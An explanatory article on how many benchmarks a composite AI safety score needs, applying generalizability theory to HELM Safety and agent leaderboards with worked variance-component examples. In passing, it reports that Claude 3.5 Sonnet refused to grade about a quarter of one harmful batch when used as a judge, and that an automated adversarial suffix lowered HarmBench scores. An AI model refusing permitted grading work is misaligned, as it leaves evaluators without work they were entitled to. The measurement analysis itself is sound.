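# How many benchmarks a composite AI safety score needs to be reliable: generalizability theory applied to safety benchmark suites

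## Composite safety scores and what it means for one to be reliable

A composite AI safety score is a single number that summarizes an AI model's results on several safety benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of test items (prompts, questions or tasks) and a rule for scoring the answers. Composite scores appear on public leaderboards and in reports that grade AI companies, and people use them mainly to claim that one model is safer than another or that a model is safe enough. People who make either claim assume that another equally sensible choice of benchmarks would have led to the same conclusion. Researchers can test this assumption, and estimate how many benchmarks a composite needs to be reliable, with generalizability theory, a branch of the statistics of testing that psychologists developed in the 1960s.

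### The HELM Safety composite

Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models runs a leaderboard called HELM Safety. In *HELM Safety*, Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) described its first version, which tested 24 language models on five benchmarks covering six categories of risk (violence, fraud, discrimination, sexual content, harassment and deception). They wanted a common set of benchmarks because developers had been reporting results on narrow, idiosyncratic ones. As of March 2024, evaluations of leading models had used only 12 of the 102 safety benchmarks published since 2018.

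| Benchmark | What a model faces | Items at launch | Scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ | Multiple-choice questions that invite a social stereotype | 58,492 | Share of correct answers |
| SimpleSafetyTests | Short, blunt requests for obviously harmful help | 100 | Two judges |
| HarmBench | Requests for help with fraud, harassment, misinformation, chemical weapons | 321 | Two judges |
| AnthropicRedTeam | Prompts from people and programs trying to draw out harmful replies | 38,961 | Two judges |
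| XSTest | Harmless prompts that sound dangerous, mixed with harmful ones | 450 | Two judges |

A BBQ item might describe a Christian and a Muslim both running from the scene of a bombing and ask who planted the bomb. The right answer is that nobody can tell. XSTest includes questions such as how to kill a Docker process, a routine computing task, and a model loses marks for refusing.

A judge is a model or rule that decides whether an answer counts as safe. BBQ doesn't need one because its questions have marked answers. For the other four benchmarks, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B each grade every response, and the benchmark score uses the mean of their grades. Kaiyom and colleagues put all five benchmark scores on a scale from 0 to 1, where higher means less risk, and take the unweighted mean. The 100 items of SimpleSafetyTests therefore count as much in total as the 58,492 items of BBQ.

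The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator: Stanford's HELM Safety Benchmark* (2025) lists the results for six models from the leaderboard's October 2025 release:

| | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Llama 4 Maverick | DeepSeek R1 | Grok-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.47 | 0.40 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.92 |
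| BBQ | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| AnthropicRedTeam | 0.99 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| XSTest | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| **Composite (mean)** | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.84 |

The composite weights its five benchmarks equally, but HarmBench has the most influence on the ranking. HarmBench scores run from 0.40 to 0.98, while no other benchmark separates the best model from the worst by more than 0.08, so the composite ranks the models in nearly the same order as HarmBench does. Without HarmBench, the six means all fall between about 0.95 and 0.98, with GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 level and Gemini 2.5 Pro slightly behind them. A safety ranking based on the bottom row therefore depends heavily on one of the five benchmarks, and adding a sixth might have changed the order.

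### Reliability and validity

HELM Safety's composite score would be reliable if the models came out in much the same order after someone reran it with another pair of judges, or replaced XSTest with a different benchmark of excessive refusal. Validity is whether that order reflects how safe the models are, and a reliable score can be completely invalid. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on measurement for AI evaluation, uses the example of a thermometer that always reads two degrees too high, which is consistent but wrong. A thermometer whose readings vary at random can't be accurate in any useful sense, which is why a score must be reliable to be valid.

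A model that refused every request would get full marks on SimpleSafetyTests, HarmBench, and any other benchmark that consists only of harmful requests. A composite of ten such benchmarks could rank models very consistently, but the ranking might reflect their willingness to answer anything at all. The HELM suite includes XSTest partly to catch this. Similarly, two judges with the same bias will agree with each other, and the Stanford AIMS Lab chapter warns that high agreement of this kind does not correct the scores. Reliability statistics detect errors that vary from one condition to the next, but an error shared by every condition stays in the average no matter how many conditions are included.

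A reliability study therefore supports only one step in the argument from a score to a claim about safety. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on using language models to rate language learners' answers, likewise says that such a study gives evidence for generalization, but that the rest of the case for a score's validity has to come from elsewhere. Kaiyom and colleagues write that their leaderboard cannot certify a model as safe because its five benchmarks neither cover every risk nor test any risk in enough depth.

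### From one error term to several

The older approach to reliability, classical test theory, starts from a very short equation:

$$X = T + E$$

Here X is the score a model got, T is its true score (roughly, the average it would get over endless repetitions of the test), and E is the error, the difference between X and T. Reliability is the share of the variance in X that comes from T. It is close to 1 when models differ a lot in T and the errors are small. In 1951 Cronbach gave test developers a formula for estimating reliability, coefficient alpha, and he revised his views on it in *My Current Thoughts on Coefficient Alpha and Successor Procedures* (Cronbach and Shavelson, 2004).

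Classical theory combines all sources of error into a single term, E. Suppose a composite safety score has a reliability of 0.6. The judges may be inconsistent, there may be too few items, or the benchmarks may rank the models differently. The reliability is 0.6 in each case, but the remedies are very different. Adding thousands of items will not help if the judges are the problem, nor will adding a third judge if the benchmarks disagree.

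Cronbach, Rajaratnam and Gleser (1963) recast reliability as how well one can generalize from one observation to a "universe of observations" that would have served just as well. With Nanda as a fourth author, they developed this idea in a 1972 book, *The Dependability of Behavioral Measurements*. Shavelson and Webb (1981), in *Generalizability Theory*, quote the book's central passage, in which reliability "resolves into a question of accuracy of generalization". Brennan and Liao (2020), in *Generalizability Theory References*, note that most researchers date the theory from the book, though the four had done most of the research in the 1960s.

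Generalizability theory lets an analyst divide the error in a score among its sources. Testing conditions can differ in several ways, and the analyst can estimate how much each contributes to the spread in scores. The calculations use analysis of variance, a standard technique for splitting the variation in a set of numbers among its sources. But Brennan (2003), in *Coefficients and Indices in Generalizability Theory*, thinks it misleading to describe the theory as analysis of variance applied to tests. Most users of analysis of variance want to know whether an effect is statistically significant. Analysts using generalizability theory don't test hypotheses. They estimate how large each source of variation is and, most importantly, decide which conditions a score should generalize to.

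### The vocabulary, applied to safety scores

The *object of measurement* is whatever the scores are meant to tell apart. In education it is usually the student; for a composite safety score it is the AI model. Studies of language models differ in their object of measurement, and a reliability figure for one object is little evidence of reliability for another. In *How many prompts, models, and runs?* the objects are learners' answers, and the language models that grade them count as a source of error. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) takes the AI system as its object and criticizes earlier applications for using the test item. It argues that those studies answered a question about annotation quality when the question of interest was whether the benchmark could tell systems apart.

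A *facet* is a condition of testing that could have been different. Benchmarks, items and judges are facets of HELM Safety. For models that work as agents, the scaffold is also a facet. The scaffold is the software around a model that sets its prompts, tools and the sequence of calls to it. The models are not a facet, because the score is meant to measure the differences between them.

Deciding which conditions count as acceptable alternatives takes judgment. Kaiyom and colleagues tried Claude 3.5 Sonnet as a judge but dropped it after it graded only 73 percent of one especially harmful batch of responses, mostly because it refused to evaluate the rest. GPT-4o graded them all. Their set of acceptable judges is therefore narrower than "any capable language model". A benchmark's name can also cover more than one set of conditions. HELM Safety gives HarmBench requests to the model directly,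 whereas the original HarmBench evaluation applies 16 attack methods to them and uses a different judge, according to Stanford AIMS Lab's *HarmBench* page. An analyst who wants to generalize to HarmBench under attack needs scores collected with those attacks.

A model's *universe score* is its average over all the conditions the analyst has declared acceptable. It replaces the single true score of classical theory, and it has a different name because a model has a separate universe score for each universe of conditions someone might care about. For example, a model's average over all benchmarks of harmful requests is one universe score, and its average over all safety benchmarks is another.

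Two conditions are *crossed* when every level of one appears with every level of the other. HELM Safety crosses models with benchmarks because it tests every model on all five. Models are also crossed with individual items. The HarmBench data released in version 1.17.0 contain 32,400 responses, which is exactly 81 models times 400 items (the item set has grown since the launch). Items are *nested* in benchmarks because each item belongs to only one, as an XSTest prompt belongs only to XSTest. If each benchmark had its own judge, an analyst couldn't tell a harsh judge from a hard benchmark, since both would lower the scores. For that reason, Brennan recommends crossing as much as possible when collecting data in *An NCME Instructional Module on Generalizability Theory* (1992).

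A facet is *random* if a repetition of the study could use different instances of it, and *fixed* if the repetition would have to use the same ones. The benchmark facet is random if the five benchmarks used are treated as interchangeable draws from a wider set. It is fixed if those five are the only ones of interest, in which case changes in a model's standing from one benchmark to another are part of what the composite measures, rather than error. At least one facet must be random, because if all are fixed there is nothing to generalize to and the error is zero by definition.

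A generalizability analysis has two stages. A *G-study* (G for generalizability) collects scores under varied conditions and estimates the *variance components*, which are how much of the spread in scores is due to models, benchmarks, judges and their combinations. A *D-study* (D for decision) uses those components to calculate how reliable a score would be under another design, such as one with eight benchmarks or a single judge. This calculation needs no new data, even if the number of benchmarks or judges differs from the G-study.

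### Two kinds of error and two coefficients

A change in test conditions can move all the scores in a set up or down together, and it can also change their order. An experiment in the HELM Safety launch shows both effects. Kaiyom and colleagues gave nine models the HarmBench requests once in plain form and once with added text that an automated attack had generated to get past the models' safeguards. With the added text, scores fell by 26 percent on average. The ranking also changed, because some models lost more than others. Claude 3 Haiku dropped from 0.913 to 0.625, and from second place to fourth, while the smaller Llama 3 model dropped only from 0.727 to 0.630 and rose from sixth place to third.

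The common drop is a *main effect* of the attack, and the reshuffling is an *interaction* between model and attack. Main effects don't change how models rank, since they shift every model's score equally, but they do affect whether a model scores above 0.9, because an easy set of conditions can raise its score past that threshold. Generalizability theory therefore has two error variances. *Relative error*, written δ, includes only the interactions that involve the object of measurement. *Absolute error*, written Δ, also includes the main effects of the facets and any interactions among them.

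Each kind of error has its own coefficient. With τ for the universe score, they are

$$G = \frac{\sigma^2(\tau)}{\sigma^2(\tau) + \sigma^2(\delta)} \qquad\qquad \Phi = \frac{\sigma^2(\tau)}{\sigma^2(\tau) + \sigma^2(\Delta)}$$

The *generalizability coefficient* G is the variance of the universe scores divided by that same variance plus relative error variance. It is the one to use for rankings. The *dependability coefficient* Φ has absolute error in the denominator and suits a pass mark. Both run from 0 to 1, and Φ can never exceed G, because absolute error contains relative error and usually something more. (In the simplest case, one set of items crossed with the objects of measurement, the estimate of G is numerically the same as Cronbach's coefficient alpha.)

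Brennan's teaching module works through an invented example in which students write essays on several prompts and several raters grade them. The structure carries over to safety scores if one reads models for students, benchmarks for essay prompts and judges for raters. The design has three prompts and two raters:

| Source of variation | Variance, single score | Variance, averaged score | Counts as |
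|---|---|---|---|
| Student (model) | 0.25 | 0.25 | Universe score |
| Prompt (benchmark) | 0.06 | 0.02 | Absolute error only |
| Rater (judge) | 0.02 | 0.01 | Absolute error only |
| Student × prompt | 0.15 | 0.05 | Both errors |
| Student × rater | 0.04 | 0.02 | Both errors |
| Prompt × rater | 0.00 | 0.00 | Absolute error only |
| All three, and the remainder | 0.12 | 0.02 | Both errors |

Averaging over three prompts and two raters divides any component that involves prompts by three, any that involves raters by two, and any that involves both by six. Relative error is then 0.09 and absolute error is 0.12, so G is 0.25/0.34 = 0.74 and Φ is 0.25/0.37 = 0.68.

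If a second investigator treats the three prompts as fixed, the 0.05 for student × prompt moves from the error into the universe score, and G becomes 0.30/0.34, or 0.88. The coefficient is higher only because the investigator is making a smaller claim, which no longer covers how the students would have done on other prompts. The data and the test are the same. A reported coefficient therefore means very little unless the reader knows which facets the analyst treated as random.

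### Why averaging sometimes works

The component that matters most for a composite safety score is the *model × benchmark interaction*, the degree to which different benchmarks put models in a different order. Its effect is visible without any formula. Take four imaginary models and three benchmarks that largely agree (1 is the safest rank):

| Model | Benchmark 1 | Benchmark 2 | Benchmark 3 | Mean rank |
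|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1.33 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1.67 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3.00 |
| D | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4.00 |

Remove any one benchmark and the worst that happens is a tie between A and B. The benchmarks share an order, each with an occasional quirk, and averaging lets the quirks cancel while the shared order remains. Now the same four models on three benchmarks that disagree:

| Model | Benchmark 1 | Benchmark 2 | Benchmark 3 | Mean rank |
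|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 4 | 2 | 2.33 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 4 | 2.33 |
| C | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2.00 |
| D | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3.33 |

Model C has the best mean, and it still does if Benchmark 1 is dropped. Dropping Benchmark 2 puts A first, and dropping Benchmark 3 puts B first. The scores were averaged exactly as before, but the ranking depends on which benchmarks happened to be in the suite. With ranks treated as scores, the estimated G for the mean of three benchmarks is about 0.95 in the case where the benchmarks agree and zero in the case where they do not. More benchmarks might eventually reveal a small, consistent difference among the models that three are too few to show, but if the models' universe scores are equal, no number of benchmarks will separate them.

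HELM Safety's real results have some of each pattern. GPT-5 is first or close to it on all five benchmarks, but Gemini 2.5 Pro is first on AnthropicRedTeam and XSTest and fourth on HarmBench. Ranks alone exaggerate this disagreement, because first and last place on XSTest are only 0.04 apart. On HarmBench, Gemini trails GPT-5 by 0.33. Variance components are calculated from scores, not ranks, so a reversal of 0.01 adds almost nothing to the interaction, while a gap as large as HarmBench's adds a great deal.

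## Setting up the study and estimating the variance components

A G-study starts from an equation that splits each score into parts. The equation determines which sources of error the analysis can tell apart.

### The design and the score equation

In a full design for a safety suite, models, scaffolds and benchmarks are crossed, meaning that every model runs under every scaffold on every benchmark, and items are nested in benchmarks. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, applied this structure to the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public comparison of AI agents. Their data cover 29,923 task attempts by 54 models under 13 scaffolds, on nine benchmarks of skills such as coding and web browsing.

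Let $X_{mabi}$ be the score of model *m* under scaffold *a* on item *i* of benchmark *b*. Then

$$X_{mabi} = \mu + \nu_m + \nu_a + \nu_b + \nu_{i:b} + \nu_{ma} + \nu_{mb} + \nu_{ab} + \nu_{mab} + \nu_{mi:b} + \nu_{ai:b} + \nu_{mai:b,e}$$

Here μ is the overall average, and each ν is a deviation that averages to zero. For instance, $\nu_b$ is how much easier benchmark *b* is than the average benchmark, and $\nu_{mb}$ is how much better model *m* does on that benchmark than expected from the model's general level and the benchmark's difficulty. The colon means "within", and *e* stands for leftover error. The variance of each ν is a variance component.

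| Component | What it measures | Counts as | Leaderboard estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Consistent differences between models | Universe score | 0.78 |
| Model × benchmark | Benchmarks order the models differently | Both errors | 0.52 |
| Model × scaffold | Scaffolds order the models differently | Both errors | 0.36 |
| Model × scaffold × benchmark | A scaffold suits a model on some benchmarks only | Both errors | 0.55 |
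| Model × item | Models differ in which items they fail | Both errors | 0.88 |
| Model × scaffold × item, and the remainder | Everything else, including chance | Both errors | 1.81 |
| Benchmark | Some benchmarks are easier | Absolute error only | 2.45 |
| Scaffold | Some scaffolds raise all scores | Absolute error only | 0.79 |
| Scaffold × benchmark | A scaffold raises all scores on some benchmarks | Absolute error only | 0.69 |
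| Item | Some items in a benchmark are easier | Absolute error only | 2.41 |
| Scaffold × item | A scaffold helps every model on some items | Absolute error only | 1.03 |

The last column gives Hardy and colleagues' estimates as standard deviations on the log-odds scale, which a later subsection explains. Their benchmarks measure capability, so the estimates for safety benchmarks could be very different.

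Ranking error consists of the five components that involve both models and some condition of testing. In the leaderboard data, the two largest components, benchmark difficulty and item difficulty, do not affect the ranking as long as every model is tested on the same benchmarks and items.

Some of the rows combine effects that the design can't separate. An item may be hard in itself, or hard only with its benchmark's format and scoring rule. Because no item appears in two benchmarks, the item component includes both effects. Similarly, if each model attempts each item only once under each scaffold, the analyst can't separate the highest-order interaction from chance differences between runs. Lee and Harris (2025), in *Reliability in Educational Measurement*, give another reason to cross conditions where possible: an analyst can add components from a crossed study to get those of a nested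 design, but can't do the reverse.

A suite that uses only one scaffold has a more serious problem of this kind. Any advantage a model gets from that scaffold counts toward its apparent universe score. The estimated model component therefore includes the model × scaffold component, and G is too high for a claim about models in general. This bias can't be detected from the data, because no model was tested under another scaffold.

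### A small example by hand

Four imaginary models take three benchmarks under one scaffold, and each score is the percentage of safe answers:

| Model | Benchmark 1 | Benchmark 2 | Benchmark 3 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 70 | 80 | 80 |
| B | 80 | 80 | 50 | 70 |
| C | 70 | 60 | 80 | 70 |
| D | 80 | 50 | 50 | 60 |
| **Mean** | 80 | 65 | 65 | 70 |

With one score per cell and one scaffold, the long equation reduces to three components: models, benchmarks, and the model × benchmark interaction mixed with everything left over. Each has a *mean square*, the sum of squared deviations divided by its degrees of freedom (the number of deviations free to vary).

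The four model means differ from the overall mean of 70 by 10, 0, 0 and −10, and the squares of these differences add up to 200. Each mean is an average over three benchmarks, so the sum of squares for models is 3 × 200 = 600. The four differences must add up to zero, which leaves three degrees of freedom, so the mean square for models is 600/3 = 200.

The benchmark means differ from the overall mean of 70 by 10, −5 and −5, and the squares of these differences add up to 150. Each mean is an average over four models, so the sum of squares is 4 × 150 = 600. With two degrees of freedom, the mean square is 600 / 2 = 300.

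**Interaction and remainder.** If models and benchmarks had only main effects, each score would equal its model mean plus its benchmark mean minus 70. For model B on benchmark 2 that comes to 70 + 65 − 70 = 65, but B scored 80, which leaves 15. The full set of leftovers is:

| Model | Benchmark 1 | Benchmark 2 | Benchmark 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | −5 | 5 |
| B | 0 | 15 | −15 |
| C | −10 | −5 | 15 |
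| D | 10 | −5 | −5 |

Their squares add up to 1,000. With (4 − 1) × (3 − 1) = 6 degrees of freedom, the mean square is 166.7.

A mean square is not yet a variance component. Even if the four models were equally safe, their averages would differ somewhat, because each average includes that model's quirks on three particular benchmarks. Statistical theory gives the value that each mean square would have on average over many repetitions of the study, known as its *expected mean square*:

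$$E(MS_{m}) = \sigma^2_{mb,e} + 3\sigma^2_{m} \qquad E(MS_{b}) = \sigma^2_{mb,e} + 4\sigma^2_{b} \qquad E(MS_{mb,e}) = \sigma^2_{mb,e}$$

The analyst puts the observed mean squares on the left and solves for the components:

$$\hat\sigma^2_{mb,e} = 166.7 \qquad \hat\sigma^2_{m} = \frac{200 - 166.7}{3} = 11.1 \qquad \hat\sigma^2_{b} = \frac{300 - 166.7}{4} = 33.3$$

The composite averages three benchmarks, so its relative error variance is 166.7/3 = 55.6. Absolute error adds 33.3/3 = 11.1 for differences in difficulty, which makes 66.7. The two coefficients are

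$$G = \frac{11.1}{11.1 + 55.6} = 0.17 \qquad\qquad \Phi = \frac{11.1}{11.1 + 66.7} = 0.14$$

Only a sixth of the variance in the composite reflects consistent differences between the models. Model A beats model D by 20 points, but the standard error of a difference between two composites is √(2 × 55.6), or 10.5 points, so A's lead is less than two standard errors.

The model component is also the average covariance between pairs of benchmarks, which measures how strongly their scores rise and fall together across models. In this example, the covariance is 33.3 for benchmarks 1 and 2 and exactly zero for the two pairs that include benchmark 3, so the average is 11.1. All the evidence that the models differ consistently in safety therefore comes from benchmarks 1 and 2.

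### Mean squares, likelihood or Bayesian estimation

The method of expected mean squares extends to designs with more facets. With scaffolds added and one average score per cell, the model component is

$$\hat\sigma^2_{m} = \frac{MS_{m} - MS_{ma} - MS_{mb} + MS_{mab}}{n_a n_b}$$

where $n_a$ and $n_b$ are the numbers of scaffolds and benchmarks. The mean square for models contains both interactions and the remainder. Subtracting the two interaction mean squares takes the remainder away twice, so the last term puts it back once. Brennan's teaching module lists the formulas for all seven components of a design with this structure. The method is quick and makes no assumption about the shape of the distributions, but in its simple form it needs every cell filled.

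*Restricted maximum likelihood* (REML) finds the variance components that make the observed scores most probable, normally without allowing negative values. "Restricted" refers to a correction for estimating the overall mean from the same data, much like dividing by n − 1 in an ordinary variance. REML and expected mean squares give the same answers if no scores are missing and no estimate is negative, but REML is the better choice when scores are missing. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) uses REML for evaluations that rely on language models, and recommends a small pilot study that varies whatever will vary in deployment.

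Bayesian estimation starts from a prior distribution for each component and updates it with the data. This gives a range of plausible values for each component, and the analyst can calculate G for each set of values. Hardy and colleagues chose this method because sparse data can make other estimates unstable. Their main analysis took about five and a half hours on a laptop processor, and they used non-Bayesian methods for some robustness checks that required hundreds of refits.

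The estimated standard deviation is nearly the same for models (0.78) and scaffolds (0.79), but the scaffold estimate is much less precise. The 95 percent interval is 0.52 to 1.07 for models and 0.06 to 1.74 for scaffolds. The leaderboard had 54 models and only 13 scaffolds, most of which ran on a single benchmark. When data are this sparse, the prior has a lot of influence, and Hardy and colleagues warn that obtaining a posterior distribution does not show that the data determined it.

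The choice of estimation method affects some components much more than others. The model × item component is about 4 percent of the total variance in the Bayesian fit (after squaring the reported standard deviations) but 0.4 percent in the non-Bayesian refits, while the model component is about 3 percent in both. Analysts can therefore check a conclusion by estimating the components in two ways, and should be suspicious of any recommendation that depends on a component that changes tenfold.

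### Benchmark averages or individual answers

The analyst can use either the average score for each combination of model, scaffold and benchmark, or every individual answer. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026), the subject of the next section, uses 80 such averages, which are easy to analyse and on the same scale as the published composite.

However, averaging over items divides the model × item component by the number of items and adds the result to the apparent model × benchmark component. G is still right for a suite with the same number of items per benchmark, but the analyst can't tell whether longer benchmarks would help. Benchmarks of different lengths also contribute different amounts of noise. If a model gives safe answers to 92 of the 100 items on SimpleSafetyTests, the score has a standard error of about 0.027 from the sampling of items. With 10,000 items and the same proportion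 of safe answers, the standard error would be about 0.0027.

Individual answers are usually pass or fail, which doesn't suit a method designed for continuous scores. The chance variance of an answer is *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the pass rate, so it is largest when *p* is 0.5 and almost zero when *p* is near 0 or 1. A logistic model handles this by applying the score equation to the *log-odds* of a safe answer, the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*), instead of to the score. The remainder then has a fixed variance of π²/3, about 3.3.

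On the log-odds scale, differences near the top of the range count for more. An increase from 0.50 to 0.51 adds 0.04, while an increase from 0.98 to 0.99 adds 0.70. In the HELM Safety results from October 2025, the gap between the best and worst of the six models is more than 14 times as large on HarmBench as on XSTest in raw scores, but only 2.6 times as large in log-odds. Analyzing log-odds therefore gives XSTest and the other nearly saturated benchmarks far more weight in measuring differences between models.

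Hardy and colleagues found the same effect at the low end of the scale. For benchmarks with many very low scores, reliability was higher on the log-odds scale than on the raw scale, most clearly on SciCode, where every model scored below 0.1. They note that their coefficients describe differences in log-odds, not percentages. A report on a composite that averages percentages should therefore give the G for that composite. An analyst who prefers the logistic model can still obtain it by simulating pass rates from the fitted model, averaging them as the suite does, and calculating G from the results.

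On any scale, the analyst needs repeated runs to separate the model-by-item interaction from chance. With one answer per item, the observed pass rate is either 0 or 1, and according to Stanford AIMS Lab's chapter, no statistic can then distinguish a model's particular weakness on an item from a chance failure.

### Negative estimates

The estimated variance component for models can be negative, even though a true variance can't be, when the mean square for models is smaller than the mean square for the interaction. This happens in the previous section's table of three benchmarks that disagree. With ranks as scores, the mean square is 1 for models and 2 for the interaction, so the estimated model component is (1 − 2)/3 = −0.33. The G of zero in that section came from replacing this estimate with zero.

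Researchers commonly set negative variance estimates to zero. *Evaluating Nonuniform Dependability Across Response Conditions* (2026), a study of automated essay scoring, does so before computing its coefficients and cites Brennan and Cronbach for the rule. However, this introduces bias. *De-biasing "bias" measurement* (2022) uses a similar estimator for differences in a model's performance between groups of people, and notes that the estimator is unbiased only if it is not cut off at zero and the standard errors are unbiased.

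Suppose the four models in the worked example were equally safe, and researchers repeated the study many times with new benchmarks. If the errors follow a normal distribution, about 55 percent of the studies would give a negative estimate of the model component and 45 percent a positive one. Replacing the negative estimates with zero would raise the average above the true value of zero. About one study in ten would also produce a G of 0.7 or more, even though the models do not differ.

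The timing of replacing a negative estimate with zero also matters. Suppose an invented study with four scaffolds and four benchmarks has mean squares of 100 for models, 10 for model × scaffold, 40 for model × benchmark and 20 for the remainder. The model × scaffold component is (10 − 20)/4 = −2.5, and the model component is (100 − 10 − 40 + 20)/16 ≈ 4.4. If the analyst sets the model × scaffold component to zero before solving for the model component, the model component is 3.75 instead. *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (2026) keeps negative values while solving for the other components and sets them to zero only for reporting. This order is better because an early replacement distorts every component calculated from it.

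REML avoids negative estimates by stopping at zero, but an estimate of zero can still be unreliable. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) fitted a design with seven models nested in families and estimated the variance between families as zero. With so few models, this is weak evidence that families don't differ. Bayesian priors, by contrast, usually allow only positive values, so the posterior mean is above zero even when the true component is zero.

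Some programs allow negative variance components. *Randomization-based models for experiments* (2013) explains that this essentially means fitting a different statistical model of how the scores vary together. In that model, a negative component for AI models means that high scores on one benchmark tend to go with low scores on another. This could plausibly happen with safety benchmarks, because an AI model that refuses more requests may do better on harmful prompts and worse on harmless ones. Reporting only "G = 0" hides this pattern, so a report should also give the original estimate.

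### Missing cells

Benchmark suites have missing results because a model was withdrawn, a scaffold didn't support it, or the test cost too much. The simplest remedy is to drop any model or benchmark with missing results. *Safety Under Scaffolding* dropped one of its six models from the reliability analysis because that model had no results on one benchmark. Dropping the benchmark instead would have kept all six models but left only three benchmarks.

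REML and Bayesian methods can use incomplete data if the conditions overlap enough. Hardy and colleagues had scores for 287 of the 6,318 possible combinations of model, scaffold and benchmark, or less than 5 percent. Nine models had run on all nine benchmarks, and one scaffold had run on eight. This overlap linked the rest of the data. We can separate consistent differences between models from model × benchmark interaction only if some models appear on several benchmarks. Some scaffolds must also appear on several benchmarks if we are to separate a scaffold's general effect from its effect on one benchmark. Eleven of the 13 scaffolds had run on only one benchmark, which helps explain the wide interval for the scaffold component.

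Missing scores also let differences in benchmark difficulty add to the ranking error, which they don't do when every model takes every benchmark. If one model skips the hardest benchmark, a plain average of its remaining scores will make it look better than it should. A fitted statistical model can adjust for this, but only if the missing scores would have followed the same pattern as the observed ones. That is doubtful if developers choose which results to submit, or if a provider's filter blocks the most dangerous requests before the model can answer them.

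### Why the number of models limits everything

Researchers estimate the model component, which is the numerator of G, from differences between models. Five models therefore provide four degrees of freedom, even if the suite contains thousands of items. Researchers can usually add more items, but that does not add a degree of freedom to this estimate as another model would.

The following table shows how little that is, even in the best possible case. It assumes that the universe score of every model in the study is known exactly, that the models are independent, and that their universe scores follow a normal distribution. The only uncertainty is whether these models represent the wider set.

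| Models | Degrees of freedom | 95% interval for the true model variance, as a multiple of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 0.32 to 13.9 |
| 5 | 4 | 0.36 to 8.3 |
| 6 | 5 | 0.39 to 6.0 |
| 10 | 9 | 0.47 to 3.3 |
| 20 | 19 | 0.58 to 2.1 |
| 54 | 53 | 0.71 to 1.5 |

With five models, the true variance could be anywhere from a third of the estimate to eight times the estimate, and measurement error makes the actual uncertainty greater. In the worked example, a standard 95 percent interval for G runs from 0 to 0.94, so the estimate of 0.17 is almost no evidence of how reliable the composite is. G also changes sharply when one model is left out. It is 0 without model A or D, 0.56 without C, and 0.67 without B. By contrast, when Hardy and colleagues removed each of their 54 models in turn, the model component stayed between 2.8 and 3.6 percent of the total variance.

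The error components can be estimated much more precisely than the variance between systems. In *Ask Which, Not How Good*, a study of benchmarks scored by language models, the error components have tens of thousands of degrees of freedom, while the variance between systems has one fewer than the number of systems. The uncertainty was about 7 percent either way for the smallest difference the benchmark could detect, but more than 100 percent for the variance between systems, even with at least 42 systems. The paper therefore uses the smallest detectable difference, which doesn't depend on the variance between systems, as its main result. A small safety study could likewise report the standard error of the composite next to G.

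Adding models helps only if they belong to the group the score is meant to compare. Old and weak models widen the spread of universe scores and so raise G, but they don't make it easier to rank the latest ones. When *Ask Which, Not How Good* restricted its analysis to ten current frontier models, the variance between systems fell to 1.9 to 4.2 percent of the total on three of its four sets of items. With the full range of systems, it had reached 19.2 percent on one set.

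### Fine-tunes and other relatives

The count of degrees of freedom also assumes that the models are independent draws from some population. Many are not, because developers often produce a new model by fine-tuning an existing one (training it further on a smaller dataset). *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) sorted 21 public models with the Llama-7B architecture into six family trees, each descended from one model trained from scratch. The paper treats any two models in the same tree as dependent. A reliability study of these 21 models would nominally have 20 degrees of freedom, but would effectively have about five if models in the same tree behaved almost identically.

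Models derived from a common base do perform similarly. *Can a Crow Hatch a Falcon?* (2025) predicted the leaderboard results of such models. Predictions based on each model's ancestry correlated 0.72 with actual overall performance, compared with 0.46 for predictions based on other characteristics. Those benchmarks measured capability. Safety behaviour might be inherited less faithfully, since a short round of fine-tuning can remove a model's tendency to refuse, so the analyst would have to check this for the suite in question.

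A large sample of AI systems can be less varied than its size suggests. The 42 systems in *Ask Which, Not How Good* are 14 models with three prompt configurations each. Hardy and colleagues count one model at two levels of reasoning effort as two models. Both approaches are reasonable if people choose between such versions, but versions of one model provide less information than separate models about how models in general differ.

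An analyst can add model families to the score equation, with models nested in them, and estimate one variance component for differences between families and another for differences within them. This describes the data more accurately, but twenty models from five families still give only four degrees of freedom for estimating the differences between families. If the budget allows ten models, ten unrelated ones give more information than two from each of five families.

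### What a bootstrap can and cannot repair

A *bootstrap* over models estimates the uncertainty in G by resampling. The analyst draws models at random from the study, with replacement, until the new sample is as large as the original, and keeps all the scores for each model drawn. The analyst then recalculates G, repeats the process thousands of times, and uses the spread of the results to form an interval. This method requires no formula for the distribution of G, works for any quantity calculated from the variance components, and shows when a result depends on one or two models. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, the bootstrap interval for G covers most of the range from 0 to 1.

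The bootstrap can't add models that nobody tested. With five models there are only 126 different resamples, ignoring order, even if we draw 10,000 times. A typical resample contains only three or four distinct models. If all five are cautious models from large companies, every resample will contain only models of that kind. The method is also biased in small samples. Before any negative values are replaced, the model component is on average a fifth smaller in the resamples than in the original data. A bootstrap interval from five models is therefore a rough guide, and reporting its endpoints to two decimal places would overstate their precision.

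Resampling fine-tunes of the same base model one at a time treats them as independent and usually makes the interval too narrow. The analyst can resample whole families instead, but the sample size is then the number of families, which may be very small.

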